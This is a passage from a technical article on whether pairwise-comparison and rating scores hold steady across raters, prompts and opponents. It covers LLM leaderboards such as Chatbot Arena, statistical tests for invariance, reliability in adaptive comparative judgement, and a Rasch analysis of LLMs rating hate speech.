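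Scores also depend on the mix of prompts because of how ties are counted. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule, which counts a tie as half a win for each model. If A wins 75% of the decisive votes but 40% of all votes are ties, A's total share is 65%, and its lead falls from 1.10 logits to 0.62. Prompts that often produce ties therefore pull scores together. The battles that Arena added in 2026 contribute only decisive votes, so they should spread the scores out if the rule still applies.

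### A score for each category

A separate fit for every category needs many votes in each. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, share information between categories instead. They arrange the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each category, and assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds within each column. They also assume that the table has *low rank*, meaning that a few underlying factors generate all of it:

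score of model *j* in category *u* = *m*<sub>j1</sub>*c*<sub>u1</sub> + *m*<sub>j2</sub>*c*<sub>u2</sub> + … + *m*<sub>jr</sub>*c*<sub>ur</sub>

Here *m* is how much of each factor a model has, *c* is how much the category draws on it, and *r* is the rank. The factors might be reasoning or coding ability. Thirty models in ten categories have 290 free scores, 29 in each category, and a rank of 3 reduces these to 108 free numbers.

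The rank also shows which kinds of prompt effect the factor model allows. With one factor and equal weights *c*, every column is the same, so the gaps between models do not depend on the category. With one factor and unequal positive weights, the models keep their order but the gaps change size, so categories differ only in discrimination. The order can change between categories only if there are at least two factors or a weight is negative.

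Li and colleagues tested the assumption on 81,150 Arena votes covering 30 models and ten non-overlapping categories. They fitted each category separately and measured how well a few factors could reproduce the resulting table of scores. Three factors accounted for about 95% of the table's sum of squares. This supports a simple structure, but it doesn't show how much the order of models changes between categories, because a single factor for general quality could account for most of the 95%.

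The remaining 5% may not be negligible. It is a share of the scores' squared size, so the typical deviation is √0.05, or about 22%, of the typical score. If scores are typically half a logit from the average, the deviation is about 19 Elo points, enough to reorder neighbouring models. Some of this deviation will be sampling error in the separate fits.

The low-rank model makes category scores more precise. Li and colleagues repeatedly drew a fifth of the votes and estimated how far Gemini 2.5 Pro stood above the average model in mathematics. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.199 logits with a separate fit and 0.151 with their most efficient low-rank method. A separate fit would need about 70% more votes to be as precise. However, the low-rank estimates are somewhat biased where the factors don't capture a model's performance in a category.

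These scores cannot show whether a model is better at mathematics than at writing. Votes determine only the differences between models, so each category has its own arbitrary zero. Li and colleagues make the scores in each column sum to zero, so Gemini's score of 0.69 in mathematics is its lead over the average of these 30 models. A lower score in writing might only mean that the other models write well.

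### A score for each prompt

Categories can still hide differences between prompts. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that requests about SQL, a database language, make up only 0.6% of Arena prompts. A stable SQL leaderboard needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect around a million votes overall to get that many. They therefore used up to 1.5 million Arena votes on 130 chatbots to train a language model that reads a prompt and outputs a Bradley-Terry score for every chatbot on that prompt.

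The test used 41,507 votes held out of training. The overall leaderboard predicted these votes better than a guess that gave every outcome the same probability. The best prompt-specific model improved on the leaderboard by several times as much as the leaderboard improved on that guess. Knowing the prompt therefore improved predictions far more than knowing only the models' average scores.

A second experiment separates interaction from differences in discrimination. Frick and colleagues built *routers*, which send each prompt to whichever of 34 chatbots should do best on it, and entered them on the Arena in January 2025 as if they were ordinary models. If prompts differed only in discrimination, the same chatbot would be best on every prompt, and a router could not beat that chatbot. All four routers scored higher than the best single chatbot, Gemini-exp-1206. The top router scored 1,389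 points and Gemini 1,364, a lead of 25 points. The lead was 51 points when Frick and colleagues compared each system's score in its worst category.

A lead of 25 points corresponds to winning about 54% of votes, so choosing the right chatbot for each prompt brought a real but modest gain. The figure comes from the best of four routers, and Frick and colleagues say that router could have done so well by chance. But a router's gain depends only on changes at the top of the ranking, so interactions among weaker models could be larger without affecting it.

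One router, which picks a model for each prompt, often sent mathematics to OpenAI's o1 and creative writing to Gemini. The same router also beat every individual model in a smaller pool on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, so the models' differing strengths are not only a matter of voters' tastes.

### How few votes can change a rank

Small prompt effects matter most where models are nearly tied. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. Trying every possible set would take too long, so their method estimates each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and refits the scores to confirm that the top changes. The set it finds may not be the smallest.

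| Comparisons | Removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes swapped first and second place between two preview versions of GPT-4. The same version had lost both votes, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets affect scores the most because the statistical model behind the scores had predicted a near-certain win. Even so, for a model with 4,000 votes, most of them fairly close contests, removing one upset raises its score by only about 0.2 Elo points. Two votes can therefore change the leader only if the top two are almost exactly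 tied.

The result shows that first place carried little information, but not that the whole leaderboard was unreliable. Huang and colleagues removed the votes that would most affect the ranking, and removing the same number at random would usually change nothing. They suggest that MT-bench is more stable because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also includes only six models, and wider gaps between them might explain much of the difference.

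Arena now reports a range of ranks for each model alongside its exact position. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. These ranges make near-ties visible, but the intervals only cover the uncertainty from a limited number of votes. A different mix of prompts could move a model outside its range.

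A small change in the mix of prompts may be enough to reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A leads model B by 1 Elo point overall, but B's score relative to A is 35 points (0.2 logits) higher on coding prompts than on the rest. If the share of coding prompts then rises by just over three percentage points, B takes the lead. Collecting more votes would reduce the influence of any single vote, but it would not prevent this reversal.

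### Linking two boards

To compare scores from two boards, or from two dates, an analyst has to put them on a common scale. This is called *linking*, and it relies on *anchors*, the models that appear on both. If the boards differ only in where zero is, the analyst averages the anchors' scores on each board and shifts one board by the difference. If the units also differ, the analyst needs at least two anchors to rescale the gaps between scores. Huang and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena fixed its published scale by always giving one model, Mixtral 8x7B, 1,114 points. This can fix the zero, but an analyst can't tell from one model whether the unit has changed.

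Suppose that K, L and M have answered both old and new prompts, and that N is a recent model that has answered only the new ones. On the old prompts N would have scored 2.5 if anyone had tested it. The table gives scores in logits for three kinds of new prompts:

| Model | Old prompts | New prompts, zero shifted | New prompts, sharper | New prompts that suit M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
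| L | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| M | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| N | not tested | 2.0 | 3.25 | 2.0 |

If only the zero shifts, every anchor drops by 0.5, and adding 0.5 to N's score of 2.0 gives the correct 2.5. With sharper prompts, the gaps between the anchors are 1.5 times as large, so the analyst has to add 0.5 to N's score of 3.25 and then divide by 1.5, which again gives 2.5. An analyst who used K as the only anchor would miss the change of unit and put N at 3.75.

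In the last column, the new prompts suit M, which gains one logit over K and L. Linking through K or L still gives N a score of 2.5, but linking through M gives 1.5, and averaging all three anchors gives 2.17. An analyst can detect the problem from the disagreement between the anchors, and can drop M if there is good reason to think it is the exception. If the anchors all disagree, however, no single shift or change of unit can link the boards.

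A linked score can also be wrong when the anchors agree. Suppose the new prompts involve long documents, and K, L and M were not trained on such material and handle it equally badly. The gaps between them stay the same, so the link looks perfect. But N was trained on long documents and beats the anchors by more than it would on the old prompts, so its linked score is too high. Agreement between the anchors shows only that their own gaps carried over to the new prompts. Checking N's score requires testing N on some of the old prompts.

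An anchor must also be the same system on both occasions, and a model's name doesn't ensure that. Arena lists some versions of the image generator Seedream 4 separately because a different company hosts them. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Where models did stay the same, Chen and colleagues found no average trend in the stronger model's share of decisive votes during 2024, so unchanged models may make usable anchors over periods of that length.

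Frick and colleagues offer a way to set the zero without anchors. One version of their model adds an imaginary bad chatbot that scores zero on every prompt, and uses "both are bad" votes to place the real chatbots relative to it. Scores on different prompts then share a meaningful zero, so one could say that a chatbot is better at mathematics than at writing. But this relies on voters keeping the same standard for "bad". Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" votes became more common over time even for pairs of models that had not changed, so this zero would drift.

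### A declared population of prompts

A defender of leaderboards can reply that a leaderboard doesn't need the gap between two models to be the same on every prompt. An election poll estimates the result for a stated population without assuming that all regions vote alike, and a leaderboard could do the same for a stated population of prompts. "Voters prefer A to B on 59% of these requests" is a clear and useful claim even if A does badly on some of them.

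*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* shows how to calculate such a result for any population. A company supplies a sample of its own requests. The method predicts how often each model would beat each of the others on every request, then fits one set of scores to the averages. In tests on mathematics and Chinese-language prompts, 100 to 250 requests were enough for the result to come close to a direct fit for the whole category. The company can therefore rank models for its own needs without collecting thousands of votes, provided the predictions are accurate for its requests and its users share the tastes of Arena's voters.

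A ranking can be useful without specific objectivity. In Rasch's terms, the comparison is local, so the population of prompts must be declared to show where it applies. Arena's overall board doesn't meet this condition, because its population is whatever visitors happen to ask, and that changed in May 2026 when Arena began counting votes from a new source. When a model's score moves after such a change, the prompts may be the cause.

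Frick and colleagues note that win rates averaged over different prompts no longer follow the Bradley-Terry formula, even if the formula holds on each prompt. The fitted scores can then depend on which models were compared and how often, so a complete description of the scores has to specify the opponents as well as the prompts. Publishing the win rate for each pair of models avoids this problem but does not place the models on a single scale.

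A fixed set of prompts also discriminates less well between models as they improve. Once every strong model answers the prompts well, the gaps between their scores shrink, even if the models still differ on harder work. Replacing the old prompts restores the discrimination, but the new scores then have to be linked to the old ones, which again depends on the anchors behaving the same way on both sets.

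Readers whose requests differ from the board's declared mix of prompts need more than the overall ranking. In the example of A and B, a company whose requests are 80% writing should choose B, even if A ranks first on a board with 70% coding prompts. If the board publishes the gap between A and B in each category, the company can work out that A is the better choice only when coding makes up more than half of its requests.

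## How to test a set of comparisons for invariance

If the gaps between objects do not depend on the raters, prompts or opponents, separate subsets of the votes should give the same scores, apart from chance variation. An analyst can check this by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to each subset and comparing the scores.

### Splitting the votes

1. Choose the split before looking at any scores. It should separate votes that might differ for a reason, such as those of teachers and examiners, or those on coding and writing prompts.
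2. Fit each part separately, after checking that its comparisons link all the objects.
3. Subtract the mean score of the shared objects from every score in each part, so that both sets centre on zero.
4. For each object, divide the difference between its two scores by √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors. By chance alone, this ratio lies outside the range from −2 to 2 about 5% of the time.

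Suppose two groups of raters compare three answers, with 100 votes on each pair in each group. Both groups prefer A to B by 75 votes to 25. Group 1 also prefers B to C by 75 to 25, and A to C by 90 to 10. Group 2 splits evenly between B and C, and prefers A to C by 75 to 25. The Bradley-Terry model fits each group's votes exactly:

| Answer | Group 1 (SE) | Group 2 (SE) | Difference (SE) | Ratio |
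|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 (0.13) | 0.73 (0.11) | −0.37 (0.17) | −2.2 |
| B | 0.00 (0.11) | −0.37 (0.10) | −0.37 (0.15) | −2.5 |
| C | −1.10 (0.13) | −0.37 (0.10) | +0.73 (0.16) | +4.5 |

The two groups agree on the gap between A and B, but all three answers seem to have moved because centring on the mean has spread C's change over the other two. The usual remedy is to leave the object with the largest ratio out of the alignment and repeat step 3. With A and B as anchors, their scores match exactly across the groups and C is 1.10 logits higher in group 2. A change in C alone is the simplest explanation of the votes, but the votes would look the same if group 2 thought less of both A and B and no better of C.

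With 50 objects, a shift of 1.10 logits in one object moves the others by only 0.02 logits. But two or three of the 50 ratios will fall outside ±2 by chance, so a cut-off of about 3.3 is safer.

The standard errors also assume that votes are independent, but votes by the same rater usually are not. A *bootstrap* accounts for this dependence. The analyst draws raters at random with replacement, along with all of each rater's votes, then refits both parts, and repeats this several hundred times. The standard deviation of the resulting differences is a better standard error.

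Splitting by opponent takes one more step, because the opponents are also being scored. The analyst picks a few target models, divides their opponents into two sets, such as strong and weak, and fits scores separately to the targets' votes against each set. Only the targets appear in both fits, so the analyst must use them to align the two sets of scores.

### One scale or a scale for each group

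The *likelihood-ratio test* combines all the differences in one figure. The log-likelihood of a fit is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the fitted model gives to the votes actually cast. Separate scales always fit at least as well as a single one, and the test is whether they fit better than chance would explain:

*D* = 2 × (log-likelihood with separate scales − log-likelihood with one scale)

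With *n* objects, a scale has *n* − 1 free scores. Giving each of *G* groups its own scale therefore adds (*G* − 1)(*n* − 1) free scores, which are the test's *degrees of freedom*. If one scale holds for everyone and the sample is large, *D* follows the chi-squared distribution with that many degrees of freedom.

In the example, the log-likelihood is −326.76 with separate scales and −337.55 with a single scale, so *D* is 21.58 with two degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce a value above 5.99 5% of the time, and a value as high as 21.58 about once in 50,000 times.

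Any program for logistic regression can run the test. Each vote is a row, and each object has a column containing 1 if it was shown first, −1 if it was shown second and 0 if it was absent. The outcome is 1 if the first object won. The analyst drops one object's column, which sets that object's score to zero. The regression's constant measures position preference. To give group 2 its own scale, the analyst adds a second copy of the columns, with zeros in every row from group 1, and compares the model's fit with and without the added columns.

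Psychometricians call this kind of failure *differential item functioning*, and researchers have since looked for it in LLM judges. AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a teaching chapter on evaluation, describes it as an interaction between item and group and lists logistic regression as one of the standard tests.

For the Rasch model, Erling Andersen published a version in 1973 that doesn't involve the pupils' abilities. It uses the probability of a pupil's pattern of right and wrong answers, given the total number right, *r*:

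P(pattern | *r*) = exp(−Σ *x*<sub>i</sub>δ<sub>i</sub>) / γ<sub>r</sub>

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the pupil got item *i* right and 0 otherwise, δ<sub>i</sub> is the item's difficulty, and γ<sub>r</sub> is the sum of the numerator over all patterns with *r* right answers. Ability has cancelled out of the formula. The analyst estimates the difficulties separately in each group and once for all groups combined, then calculates *D* from these conditional probabilities. With *k* items, the test has (*G* − 1)(*k* − 1) degrees of freedom.

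With two items, the test uses only pupils who got exactly one right. Suppose a weak class and a strong class each have 80 such pupils, and 60 in the weak class and 40 in the strong class got item 1 right. The estimated gap in difficulty is 1.10 logits in the weak class and zero in the strong class. *D* is 10.8 with one degree of freedom, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84. Analysts often form the groups by total score because items with unequal discrimination, like the flat and steep items described earlier, change in relative difficulty as ability rises.

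### Residuals of raters and objects

Splitting requires the analyst to guess which groups differ. Residuals can point to a single odd rater or object without such a guess. If the fitted model gives A a probability *p* of winning, and *x* is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, the residual is *x* − *p*. The *weighted mean square*, also called *infit*, divides the squared residuals by their expected size:

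infit = Σ (*x* − *p*)² / Σ *p*(1 − *p*)

The sums cover all the votes by one rater or all the comparisons of one object. The expected value of infit is about 1. Suppose a rater judges 20 pairs, each with a gap of one logit, so the better object should win 73% of the time. Infit is 0.96 if the rater chooses the better object 15 times, 1.54 if the rater tosses a coin and chooses it 10 times, and 0.37 if the rater chooses it all 20 times. A high value therefore suggests carelessness or unusual criteria, and a low one suggests sharper discrimination than the model assumes.

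Whitehouse and Pollitt calculated infit for their 23 judges of geography essays. The mean was 0.78, and they classed judges above 1.14, two standard deviations above the mean, as misfits. One judge exceeded this threshold, and three more were over one standard deviation above the mean. Three of these four judges had no relevant experience as examiners. The essays came from an exam usually taken at 17. Judges who taught only for the GCSE, the exam taken at 16, averaged 1.19, while those who taught only at the higher level averaged 0.67. Judges who took longer over their decisions also tended to fit worse. Twenty of the 564 essays were misfits under a similar rule.

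A mean well below 1 partly results from having few comparisons per score. Whitehouse and Pollitt estimated 563 free scores from 3,519 comparisons, about six per score, so the scores partly fitted chance results, which made the residuals smaller. Also, a limit based on the mean and spread of the same judges only picks out judges who differ from the rest.

Infit can miss large differences when no group is in the minority. In the earlier pool of accuracy and clarity raters, the two halves disagreed by 4 logits about the gap between A and B. If each rater judges all three pairs equally often, everyone's expected infit is 1.03. The accuracy raters fit better than expected on one pair and worse on another, and the two deviations nearly cancel. Fitting the model to each half separately would show the disagreement.

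### Checking cycles

To test the cycle condition, the analyst adds the observed logits around three objects and divides the sum by its standard error, √Σ(1/*w* + 1/*l*), where *w* and *l* are the wins and losses on each pair. The sum should be zero if the condition holds. In Cattelan's survey of students, the sum for London, Paris and Stockholm differs from zero by about 0.2 logits, with a standard error of 0.26, so there is no sign of a failure. The standard error is only approximate because the same students voted on all three pairs.

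A likelihood-ratio test can check all the cycles together by comparing the Bradley-Terry model with one in which every pair has its own logit. If raters have compared every pair of the *n* items, the test has (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 degrees of freedom. The chi-squared approximation is unreliable when many pairs have only a handful of votes, as on most leaderboards. The analyst can instead simulate votes from the fitted Bradley-Terry model several hundred times, keeping the number of votes on each pair, and count how often the likelihood-ratio statistic *D* is at least as large as in the real data.

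Cycle checks and splits detect different failures. Pooling the two groups in the table above gives 150 to 50 for A over B, 125 to 75 for B over C and 165 to 35 for A over C. These logits sum to 0.06 around the cycle, with a standard error of 0.29, so the pooled votes pass the cycle check even though the groups place C 1.10 logits apart. If every group shares the same cycle, a split by group will show no difference between them.

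### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Factor analysts test invariance in steps. They suppose that a response depends on the attribute through a straight line:

response = intercept + loading × true level + error

The *loading* is how much the response rises with each unit of the attribute, and the *intercept* is the expected response when the attribute is at zero. The analyst adds one requirement at a time and checks whether the fit becomes clearly worse:

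| Level | What must be the same in every group | Counterpart in pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which responses reflect which attribute | One set of scores fits the votes within each group |
| Metric | The loadings | The groups have the same unit |
| Scalar | The intercepts | The groups have the same origin, and no object has a shift of its own |

"Scalar" here refers to the intercepts, not the unit of the scale. A fourth level, *strict* invariance, also requires equal error variances. Pairwise votes cannot distinguish this requirement from metric invariance, because doubling every loading has the same effect on the votes as halving the typical error.

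An analyst can test the metric level by fitting one set of scores with a separate scaling factor for each group. This adds *G* − 1 free parameters to the single-scale model. Fitting separate scores for each group adds another (*G* − 1)(*n* − 2), and if this improves the fit further, the relative positions of particular objects differ between groups beyond that scaling.

The scalar level is only partly testable. A group's intercept is the same for every object, so it cancels from each comparison, as severity does. Similarly, if every model on a leaderboard improved by one logit between March and June, the votes would not change. Because the votes cannot reveal a shift that all objects share, the analyst can show that the gaps between objects are invariant but not that their overall level is. A shift in one object is detectable, but only relative to the others, as with C.

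### How many votes a test needs

A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that there were too few votes. Suppose two groups each cast *N* votes on the same pair, and the true split is fairly even. A test at the 5% level then has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7.9/√*N* logits:

| Votes in each group | Difference it will usually detect | If group 1 splits evenly, group 2 must choose A |
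|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 logits | 69% of the time |
| 1,000 | 0.25 logits | 56% |
| 10,000 | 0.08 logits | 52% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 logits | 50.6% |

The test will usually miss a difference of half a logit (about 87 Elo points) with 100 votes, but will usually flag a difference of 4 Elo points with 100,000. Factor analysts' tests also flag small differences when surveys are large, so many factor analysts also look at the change in a fit index that runs from 0 to 1, and count a drop of more than 0.01 as a failure of invariance.

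With pairwise scores, testers can simply state beforehand how large a difference would matter. A company that would change its decision only for a shift of 0.2 logits or more can calculate a confidence interval for the difference between groups and compare it with that threshold. An interval from −0.05 to 0.12 supports invariance for that purpose, and one from 0.25 to 0.40 rejects it. An interval from −0.3 to 0.5 is too wide to settle the question, so the company needs more votes. The first and last intervals both include zero, so the *p*-value alone cannot distinguish those two cases.

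### Separation reliability

Studies of comparative judgement in schools usually report another figure, the *separation reliability*. It is the share of the variance in the estimated scores that is not due to estimation error:

separation reliability = (variance of the scores − mean squared standard error) / variance of the scores

The scores in Whitehouse and Pollitt's study had a standard deviation of 4.96 logits and a typical standard error of 0.81. Squaring these gives variances of 24.6 and 0.66, and so a reliability of 0.97. Whitehouse and Pollitt contrast this with a correlation of 0.59 between markers on a similar question in another study.

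Reliability depends on how much the objects differ as well as on how precisely they are measured. If the standard error were still 0.81 but the true scores had a standard deviation of only one logit, reliability would be 0.60. Luck Lab's *Why experimentalists should ignore reliability and focus on precision* illustrates this with two imaginary researchers who measure reaction times in the same way. One carelessly lets testing conditions vary between participants, which spreads out the results, and so reports a higher reliability than the other.

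The error term in the formula covers only the chance variation that comes from having a limited number of votes. AIMS Lab's chapter splits the variance of responses into parts for persons, items, their interaction and what remains, and counts only the persons' part as reliable. Separation reliability has no term for interactions between raters and objects. In the pool of accuracy and clarity raters, 1,000 votes on each pair give a reliability above 0.99, and more votes would bring it closer to 1, although the two kinds of rater disagree about the gaps.

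Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, asked what this statistic measures. They used data from 26 groups of raters who had judged things like essays, mood boards and job applications. The average reliability was 0.80. They split each group into halves in every possible way, or in up to 1,000 ways for large groups, then fitted a model to each half's judgements and correlated the two sets of scores. The reliability of one half roughly matched the correlation between the halves, so they interpreted scale separation reliability as a measure of agreement between raters.

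The two figures matched only loosely. For a single assessment, they could differ by 0.25 to 0.3 in either direction, which Verhavert and colleagues considered small. The reliability of a whole assessment also tended to exceed the correlation between its halves. This is expected because each half has only half the votes. If a whole assessment has a reliability of 0.80, its halves should correlate at about 0.67.

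More importantly for invariance, most of these were splits of a single pool of raters. Each half of a mixed pool has, on average, the same mix of tastes, so their scores can agree well even if two kinds of rater disagree. Five of the assessments did have separate groups of raters, such as medical professors and laymen, and there too the reliability was close to the correlation between groups. But Verhavert and colleagues had not matched these groups for size or expertise, and a difference in unit does not affect a correlation.

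### Adaptive pairing

Whitehouse and Pollitt obtained their 0.97 from only 2.2% of the possible pairs by using *adaptive comparative judgement*, which chooses pairs as results come in. They paired essays at random in the first round, then paired essays with equal numbers of wins in the next two, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, the software matched essays with similar estimated scores. A close contest gives more information than one with an obvious winner, so fewer comparisons should be needed.

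Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate the separation reliability. They obtained values above 0.8 even from random data, where the true reliability is zero.

To see how this can happen, suppose 16 essays are equally good and judges choose by tossing a coin. After four Swiss rounds, one essay has four wins, four have three, six have two, four have one and one has none. Random pairing would give similar totals, but in the Swiss rounds the lucky essays won against other lucky essays. In the Bradley-Terry model, beating a high-scoring opponent raises an essay's score more, so the scores spread further apart. Later rounds match each essay with its neighbours on this stretched scale, so judges rarely compare the top essays with the bottom ones.

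Whitehouse and Pollitt's scale ran from −12.7 to 10.5 logits. Taken literally, that range means the odds that a judge would prefer the best essay to the worst are about 12 billion to one, which no one could have checked with 3,519 comparisons. Their essay scores also correlated at only 0.63 with the original marks, though they suspected that the complicated mark scheme was part of the reason.

The effect also appears with real judges. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, compared an adaptive study with one that paired essays at random. According to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, the material was 150 scripts from a GCSE paper, and each study had a separate set of examiners. To measure the inflation, the researchers also had judges compare every pair in a subset of the essays, which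 tests the large gaps directly. In their final analysis, correcting for the stretched scale lowered the adaptive study's reliability from a reported 0.97 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the random study.

After correction, the adaptive study's scores were still more reliable, but the scores from random pairing correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different essay by the same pupil. The adaptive study's higher reliability therefore brought no visible gain in validity. The examiners also differed between the studies, which may explain some of the contrast.

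Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, note that the separation reliability can also be too high when raters judge by different standards, and perhaps when the objects differ little. They used simulations, where the true scores are known, to compare the separation reliability with the squared correlation between true and estimated scores. The simulations used random pairs and raters who all followed the same Bradley-Terry model, conditions in which they expected no overestimate. Estimating the spread of the scores still took many comparisons, though the reliability could be useful with fewer. They recommend 41 comparisons per object, compared with about 12 in Whitehouse and Pollitt's study, but note that the number depends on how many objects there are and how much they vary.

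### The developers' reply

The developers accepted that the inflation in reliability was real. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes what happened from the perspective of the project at Goldsmiths, University of London, that created the method's software. The company running the software had itself found a problem when two teams of judges ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays. The reliability was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. Two earlier studies of mathematics had found correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 with reliabilities of about 0.9.

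The essay results have two possible explanations, and the correlation cannot distinguish between them. If the true reliability was only about 0.64, the teams agreed as closely as the precision of their scores allowed, and the whole discrepancy came from an inflated reliability estimate. If it really was 0.95, the teams were judging by different criteria, and the scores were not invariant. The developers looked for the fault in the way the essays were paired.

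Rangel-Smith and Lynch ran simulations with 100 objects and published a remedy for inflated reliability in 2018. The inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges could not easily tell the objects apart. The original software had aimed for pairs about 0.67 logits apart. Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended pairing objects at least 1.5 logits apart and not trusting the reliability before 15 rounds, or pairing objects at least 2.5 logits apart and not trusting it before 12. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 logits and 15 rounds seemed sensible, and that 1.9 logits was a realistic standard deviation for the scores. Whitehouse and Pollitt's scores had a standard deviation of 4.96 after twelve and a half rounds.

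Bramley also asked whether adaptive pairing is worth using, since random pairing gives a secure result with somewhat more work. Kimbell replied that pairing can be more or less adaptive, and that moderately adaptive pairing keeps most of the efficiency. In Rangel-Smith and Lynch's simulations, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability up to ten rounds sooner than random pairing, but only when judges could tell the objects apart well.

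The software's present owner now recommends fewer comparisons. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* says that the inflation has been "understood and addressed". It cites a 2025 analysis of over 100 datasets to argue that ten comparisons per object can often be enough, with a target reliability of 0.8 for important decisions. Ten comparisons amount to about ten rounds, fewer than the developers' own remedy required before anyone should trust the figure. The company has a commercial interest in lighter workloads, but it advises users to check rankings against other evidence, because consistent judges may still be judging the wrong thing.

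A higher target would not make up for the missing test of invariance. Sixteen of Whitehouse and Pollitt's judges had recent experience as examiners and seven had none, so comparing these two groups would have been a natural test. But the seven made only about 1,070 comparisons, fewer than four for each essay, so a separate scale for them would have been almost useless. With the same effort, both groups could have judged a smaller set of essays to test invariance directly. Twenty essays make 190 pairs, so five votes on each pair would take 950 comparisons per group. Each essay would then have a standard error of roughly a quarter of a logit in each group, which is enough to detect any essay on which examiners and other teachers differ by a logit or more.

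## Language models as judges

LLM judges make it practical to fit a separate scale for each judge, because every model can judge every object at little cost, several times if necessary. Researchers can then compare the scales. Most researchers have used direct ratings, such as marks out of five, and only some of the effects they found would remain in pairwise comparisons.

### The many-facet Rasch model

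The Rasch model has terms for an object and a question. A rating also involves a rater, and usually more than two possible answers. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which Linacre set out in 1989, has a term for each of these. If P<sub>k</sub> is the probability that the rater chooses category *k* of the rating scale, and P<sub>k−1</sub> the probability of the category below it, then

ln [ P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub> ] = θ − δ − α − τ<sub>k</sub>

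Here θ is the object's level, δ the question's difficulty, α the rater's severity and τ<sub>k</sub> the *threshold* for category *k*, which is how hard it is to move up to that category from the one below. Suppose a question with difficulty 0 has three answers, "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", with thresholds of −1 for "neutral" and 1 for "agree". For an object at level 1, a rater with severity 0 chooses "agree" 47% of the time, and a rater with severity 1 does so 21% of the time.

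When one rater answers the same question about two objects, δ, α and τ<sub>k</sub> are the same for both and cancel in the difference. The model therefore gives specifically objective comparisons if the data fit it. An analyst can check the fit by adding a term that changes a rater's severity only for certain questions or objects, an effect psychometricians call *differential rater functioning*.

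### Nine models rate hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied this model to a collection of social media comments that 11,143 people had rated. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, including its sentiment, whether it was respectful, insulting or dehumanising, whether it called for violence or genocide, and whether it was hate speech. The object's level θ is how hateful the comment is, so a more severe rater requires a higher θ before calling a comment hateful. Nine LLMs from eight companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same questions about up to 5,990 comments. The LLMs rated the comments directly and did not compare pairs of them.

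Sachdeva and Boudol first built a scale from the models' ratings alone. It put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide lay much further apart on the models' scale, while the milder questions had similar spacing on both. The two scales were aligned through only one question, on sentiment, which isn't enough to detect a change of unit. A change of unit can't be the whole explanation, though, because it would have stretched the spacing of the milder questions too.

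They then fixed the comment and question parameters at the values estimated from human ratings and estimated each model's severity. All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, ranging from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama. On the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were therefore about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a larger set of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52), and so closer to the human median.

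A single severity for each model did not describe the ratings well. Of the 90 terms for specific pairs of model and question, 30 were significant. Every model was more likely to answer yes to the plain question about hate speech than its general severity implied, and most were less likely to identify dehumanisation, violence or genocide. About 88% of both people and models rated one comment about disabled people as a call for violence, but 75% of the people and only 11% of the models also rated it as a call for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret the wording of the severe questions more literally.

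Of 126 terms, each pairing a model with a group targeted by comments, 82 were significant. All nine models had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds and the less capable ones had lower thresholds. Sachdeva and Boudol do not state the significance level behind these counts. At the loosest level marked in their charts, a *p*-value below 0.1, about 9 of the 90 and 13 of the 126 would be significant by chance, so both counts far exceed chance even at that level.

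Finally, they reversed the order of the questions, so that genocide came first and sentiment last. This made most models more severe, though the change was significant only for the four least capable. For those four, the odds of moving up to the more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84.

In a pairwise design, where one judge decides which of two comments is more hateful, many of these effects would disappear:

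| Effect in the direct ratings | Would it cancel in pairs? |
|---|---|
| General severity | Yes |
| Order of the questions | Yes, if it shifts severity equally for both comments |
| Judge and question | Yes, if the judge compares both comments on the same question |
| Judge and target group | Only if both comments target the same group |

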